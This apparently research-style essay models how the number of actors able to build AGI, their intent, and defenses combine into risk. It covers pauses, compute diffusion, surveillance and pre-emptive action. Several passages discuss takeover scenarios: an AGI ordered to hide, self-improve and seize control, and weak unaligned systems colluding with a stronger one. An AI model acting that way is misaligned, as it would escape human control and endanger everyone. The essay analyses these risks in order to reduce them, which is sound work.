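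An international agreement could cap N for a while, but Gan's model suggests that the cap would get harder to maintain. In the model, two rival countries agree to stop advancing when one is six months behind the other. Their stocks of chips keep growing, and compute doubles every six months. At the start of the pause, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with the halted leader. Two years later, it would need less than six months, even though neither side's AI has improved.

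Each side then has less time to respond to cheating and has to pay for closer monitoring to deter it. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth the cost after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 32 months, and doubling it makes the agreement not worth signing at all. These figures depend on payoffs Gan assumed for illustration, but the same problem would arise in any pause that lets chips pile up. With many more than two parties, there would be more to monitor.

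Growth could also end abruptly, because the first AGI might change the world so much that later actors never get their turn.

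## Whether a late and poorly funded builder would matter

The calculations so far count attempts to build AGI, but an attempt leads to catastrophe only if the world is still vulnerable when it happens. By the time an AGI costs $1 million to train, companies and states that paid a thousand times as much will probably have had their own for years. A later builder would hardly matter if the earlier ones had used their systems to prevent anyone else from building AGI, but might matter a great deal if they had mostly used them for commercial products such as office software.

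### If the first AGI settles everything

One reader of Bergal's post objected that latecomers would not matter, because the reader expected one of the first few capable actors to build AGI and quickly change the world.

Taken literally, this objection removes N, the number of capable actors, from the calculation. Suppose each capable actor deliberately builds unaligned AGI at a steady yearly rate p, and builds AGI for ordinary reasons, such as profit, at a rate r. If the first AGI decides the future, the chance that it is a deliberately unaligned one is

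p/(p + r)

N drops out because extra actors bring both kinds of build forward equally. If p is 0.1 percent a year and r is 20 percent, the answer is 0.5 percent, whether there are ten actors or 10,000. (An AGI built for ordinary reasons could still be unaligned by accident.)

The same reader allowed two exceptions. One is a large hardware surplus combined with poor secrecy about how to build AGI. If chips are already plentiful when somebody finds the method, thousands of actors could become capable within weeks. Only one of them can be first, but the first AGI may need time to secure the world. If it needs a year and p is 0.1 percent, the chance of a deliberate unaligned build during that year is 1 percent with ten capable actors and over 99.9 percent with 10,000.

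A surplus is more likely if AGI comes from a new idea. Another reader guessed that a new method could become much cheaper in under a year, because nobody has found the shortcuts yet, while a familiar method that barely works on the world's largest cluster might take a couple of years to get that much cheaper.

The other exception is a ban or restriction that holds for a while. Suppose a ban reduces r to 0.1 percent a year because most actors obey the law, but deliberate builders ignore it and p stays at 0.1 percent. The first AGI then has an even chance of being deliberately unaligned. If ten actors can build AGI at the start and their number grows 3.9-fold a year, the median wait for the first AGI is between three and four months without the ban and nearly three years with it. About 480 actors could build AGI by the end of the longer wait, compared with 15 by the end of the shorter one,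 and governments might not know about most of the 480. The ban would work much better if it also slowed the research that makes training cheaper, or if inspectors caught secret projects. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* similarly predicts that a joint pause by developers would work only while few actors have the dangerous capability.

A pause by one company is far too small to have this effect. In November 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. Dario Amodei called this delay very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, in an announcement quoted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*. But the AI Futures Project, a research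 group that models AI progress, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the estimate is slightly too low. Most progress continued during the delay because research and development did. Anthropic had said that a pause by one laboratory would change who was in front without producing the wider deliberation it wanted, in a passage quoted by Downes (2026) in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

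Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and probably an international agreement, because the US lead over China is much too short. In July the AI Futures Project proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reports. If ten actors could build AGI in 2027 and N grew 1.65-fold a year during the delay, more than 6,000 could build it by 2040. The proposal would slow research, which should reduce this growth, but it would also spread power across more companies and countries, which could increase N.

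### If the first AGI settles little

Another reader of Bergal's post expected gradual progress, in which the first AGI would have little influence. In this reader's example, one giant project has an AGI that costs $10 billion to deploy, a hundred slightly weaker systems cost $100 million each, and a million weaker ones cost $10,000 each. Each group costs $10 billion in total, as in a power law with an exponent of 1. The many weaker systems are together more powerful than the few best ones.

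Latecomers can still build AGI in such a world, but each of them is less dangerous. A poor builder's unaligned system would be one of a million, and the others could oppose it. The first AGI's lack of influence is therefore not enough on its own to justify worrying about the last one.

The example assumes that running a system costs a lot compared with developing it. If running it is cheap, there could be a huge number of copies of the best system, and whoever controls them matters most. The example also assumes the systems don't cooperate. One reader thought that even the $10,000 systems might conspire with the most advanced one, so a weak unaligned AGI could be dangerous as an ally. Another replied that humans are intelligent but often fail to coordinate, and that AI designs could vary far more than humans do.

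### What a head start buys

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown explain why rich actors should stay ahead. Better chips and algorithms make a given level of performance cheaper (the access effect), but they also let a given budget buy more performance (the performance effect). If everyone shares these improvements, followers cannot benefit without the leaders benefiting too.

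The paper illustrates this with three types of actor that initially lack a "Capability X". A large compute investor reaches it first, then a secondary actor, such as a company with a moderate budget, and finally an individual. Heim and Pilz add in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a summary of the paper, that the large investor may already have a more dangerous Capability Y when the secondary actor reaches X.

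Suppose X costs $1 billion at first, its price falls 3.9-fold a year, and three actors have $1 billion, $10 million and $100,000 to spend. The second actor can afford X after 3.4 years, when the first actor's $1 billion buys a training run that would have cost $100 billion at the start. The third can afford X after 6.8 years. Falling prices don't change the ratio between their budgets, so the first actor always has 100 times the second's effective compute and 10,000 times the third's.

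A large advantage in compute may produce only a small advantage in performance. Programs that recognize handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, and further spending has improved them little since. If AGI has a similar ceiling, poorer actors will catch up with the leaders' performance, although the leaders could still run many more copies. But a slight edge can decide a direct contest, as in high-speed trading.

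The three-actor example assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone benefits equally from new methods, and that actors can use only models they trained themselves. The first two assumptions mostly understate the leaders' advantage. AI companies' investment rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mainly among the biggest spenders, and these companies now keep more of their methods secret. The third assumption understates what latecomers can do, since they can download or steal a stronger model. Some dangerous systems also need little compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much compute to train as GPT-3, and similar tools could help someone design a pathogen.

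Heim and Pilz call the time between a leader's discovery of a capability and its wider spread the "critical period". Leaders can use it to warn governments and build defenses. It may be very short when the follower is rich, since Amodei says US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. For a builder with $100,000, it would be nearly seven years in the example above, which leaves much more time to prepare.

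### When a lead doesn't protect

A lead helps only if stronger AI can stop weaker AI. In computer security it often could, because a better model can find a flaw first and developers can fix it before attackers use it. Defense may be harder in biology. Pilz, Heim and Brown warn that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker model helped design. Attackers can also choose the field where defense is weakest.

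Leaders who can't control their best systems may be unable to use them for defense. Even controllable systems might need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without waiting for a human, which creates new risks. Protecting people from manipulation by AI could mean monitoring their private messages.

In Bergal's scenario, safe AGI comes first but cannot protect the world. This is the clearest case of a lead that doesn't help. The reader who had raised the objection about order found the scenario plausible, and recognized that it more or less contradicted the claim that the first AGI would quickly change everything.

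The balance between attack and defense can change, though. In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) contrasts Bostrom's vulnerable world with a "Friendly World", where technology is extremely unlikely to make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even without much stronger policing or global government. He also points out that whether a molecule can cause a pandemic depends partly on how well existing immune systems respond to it. Similarly, the damage an unaligned AGI could do would depend on how people had prepared for it.

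Seth Herd (2024), in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, argues that solving alignment might not be enough. The first aligned AGIs will probably obey their owners, because people in charge like power and because obedience seems easier to build than good values. If AI improves fairly slowly, it will be difficult to use an early AGI to prevent all others. This would require sabotaging rival projects and monitoring everyone afterwards, which could fail or start a nuclear war. If nobody prevents other AGIs, their number grows until some owner orders one to hide, improve itself and take over. The first to attack probably wins, so the most ruthless owner has an advantage over better people who wait.

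One commenter found this contradictory, because if the first attack wins, the winner must be able to stop later AGIs from displacing them, so preventing other AGIs can't be that difficult. Herd agreed that both need the same capabilities, but answered that preventing other AGIs could succeed and still be very bloody, so decent people would put it off while worse ones went ahead. After the discussion, Herd expected the first groups with AGI to try to prevent others before the technology spread, even at some risk.

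Herd worries about obedient AGI in bad hands, but a deliberately unaligned AGI could also hide and improve itself. This argument applies better to early builders than to late ones. If an AGI's abilities doubled every month, a one-year head start would make the leader about 4,000 times as capable as the newcomer. A late builder would matter only if it could overtake earlier ones that had held back, perhaps because they obeyed laws or feared a war, or if its weaker system could do irreparable harm before stronger ones noticed it.

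### How many attempts get through

The stopping probability d combines all this into one number. If attempts fail independently, the expected number of successful builds is Np(1 − d). The table shows the chance of at least one success if each actor has a single 1 percent chance of trying.

| Chance of stopping an attempt (d) | 10 actors | 100 actors | 1,000 actors | 10,000 actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
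| 0% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 90% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

Raising d from 90 to 99 percent cuts the share of attempts that succeed from one in ten to one in a hundred, but a tenfold rise in N cancels that gain. If N grows 3.9-fold a year and p is a yearly chance, keeping the yearly risk constant would require d to rise from 90 to 99 percent in 1.7 years and to 99.9 percent in another 1.7.

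A late and poorly funded builder could be harder to stop than a rich one because its training run is harder to notice, or easier to stop because its system is probably weaker. Suppose inspectors find 95 percent of large projects and 50 percent of small ones. Of the systems that inspectors miss, defenders contain half of the large ones and 98 percent of the small ones. Then d is 97.5 percent for large projects and 99 percent for small ones. But if defenders can contain only half of the small systems too, d falls to 75 percent for small projects, and a small project is ten times as likely to succeed as a large one.

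Whether strong AI can contain weak AI may also have the same answer for every builder. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that defense works 99.9 percent of the time and a 10 percent chance that it never works. The average d is about 90 percent, and at that value the table gives a 63 percent chance of a successful build among 1,000 actors. The correct figure is 11 percent, nearly all of it from the case where defense never works. Finding out early whether defense works would therefore be more useful than refining the estimate of N.

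### What each remedy costs

Halving N, p or the share of attempts that succeed would halve the expected number of successful builds, and halving all three would cut it to an eighth. But the measures needed to reduce each one would affect different people and have different drawbacks.

Limiting N works whatever the actors want. High training costs limit it at first, but later it takes chip controls, licensing or secrecy. Bostrom considers secrecy a stopgap, because others can rediscover an idea, and restrictions on materials don't work if the ingredients are everywhere. A small N is also dangerous because it concentrates power, which the AI Futures Project wants to spread more widely. With three capable actors and a p of 1 percent, the risk of a deliberate unaligned build is only about 3 percent, but three organizations then control a technology that nobody else can match.

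Lowering p is fairly easy while there are few actors. Bostrom suggests that if a dangerous biological technology at first required a particular type of laboratory, screening job applicants there more closely could noticeably reduce the risk for the first few years. AI companies could likewise screen the people with access to their largest training runs. But neither punishment nor the principle of conformity would deter the most determined builders, so some people would probably still be willing to build AGI.

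Raising d can work even when there are many actors and a few can't be deterred. The obvious way to raise it is surveillance. Bostrom describes an extreme version, the "High-tech Panopticon," in which everyone wears a tag around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI analyzes the recordings as they come in and alerts human officers to anything suspicious. Bostrom calculates that if this cost about $140 per person a year, monitoring the whole world would cost less than 1 percent of global GDP.

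The political harm could be far greater. Surveillance on that scale could help despots prevent rebellion or let an intolerant majority suppress unusual ways of life. Because some countries might refuse to take part, surveillance could also require strong global governance. If a bad ideology captured a world government, there might be no rival left to show a better way. Bostrom recognizes these dangers and doesn't claim that surveillance would be worth them overall.

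False alarms are another problem. Suppose 0.1 percent of actors are secretly building unaligned AGI, and inspectors catch 99 percent of them but also wrongly accuse 1 percent of everyone else. They would accuse about ten innocent actors for every real builder, or about 100 if only 0.01 percent were builders. Bostrom thinks the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every plotter after the loss of a few great cities, but there might be no comparable disaster to warn people about unaligned AGI.

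For AI, watching chips is much less intrusive than watching people, at least at first. Pilz, Heim and Brown think that a few cloud providers probably own a large share of AI compute. These companies could check their customers and shut down dangerous systems. As training gets cheaper, though, inspectors would have to watch ever smaller machines, until the monitoring began to resemble Bostrom's universal surveillance. Herd mentions that encryption might preserve privacy under such surveillance, but doesn't know whether it can.

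A surveillance system could take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning. Bostrom suggests that states could build the system in advance and leave most of it unused, although this would already cause some of the harms.

### Must aligned AI stop the others?

The arithmetic sets a limit on Np(1 − d) without determining how to meet it. With 1,000 actors and a single 0.1 percent chance that each one tries, keeping the total risk below 1 percent requires a d of about 99 percent. Inspectors, better defenses and reluctant engineers could all contribute to that, and a lower N or p would reduce the d required. The arithmetic alone therefore doesn't show that whoever first builds an aligned AGI must use it to stop everyone else, although some people conclude this from the growing number of actors.

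The conclusion also requires assumptions about conflict between AIs. According to Eli Tyre, whom Herd quotes, a pre-emptive act is needed only if the conflict favors the attacker or the more intelligent side, and if the winning technology is cheap or can be developed in secret. If intelligence decides the outcome, leaders have good reason to fear each other, but less reason to fear someone who arrives years later with a weaker system. A late builder is most dangerous if attackers have the advantage even when they are weaker. In that case, an aligned AGI would also find it hardest to protect the world without preventing the late builder from attempting AGI.

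Even then, there are milder options than sabotaging other people's projects. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. An aligned AGI could find security flaws, help develop vaccines or look for suspicious use of chips, while courts and governments decide how to act on what it finds.

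Pre-emption is also dangerous. If it removed a 9.5 percent risk from unaligned AGI but had a 20 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, it would increase the total danger unless the war would be less than about half as bad as unaligned AGI. The chance that someone attempts pre-emption also rises with the number of actors. If five leading actors each had an independent 10 percent chance of deciding to stop all the others by force, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one would try.
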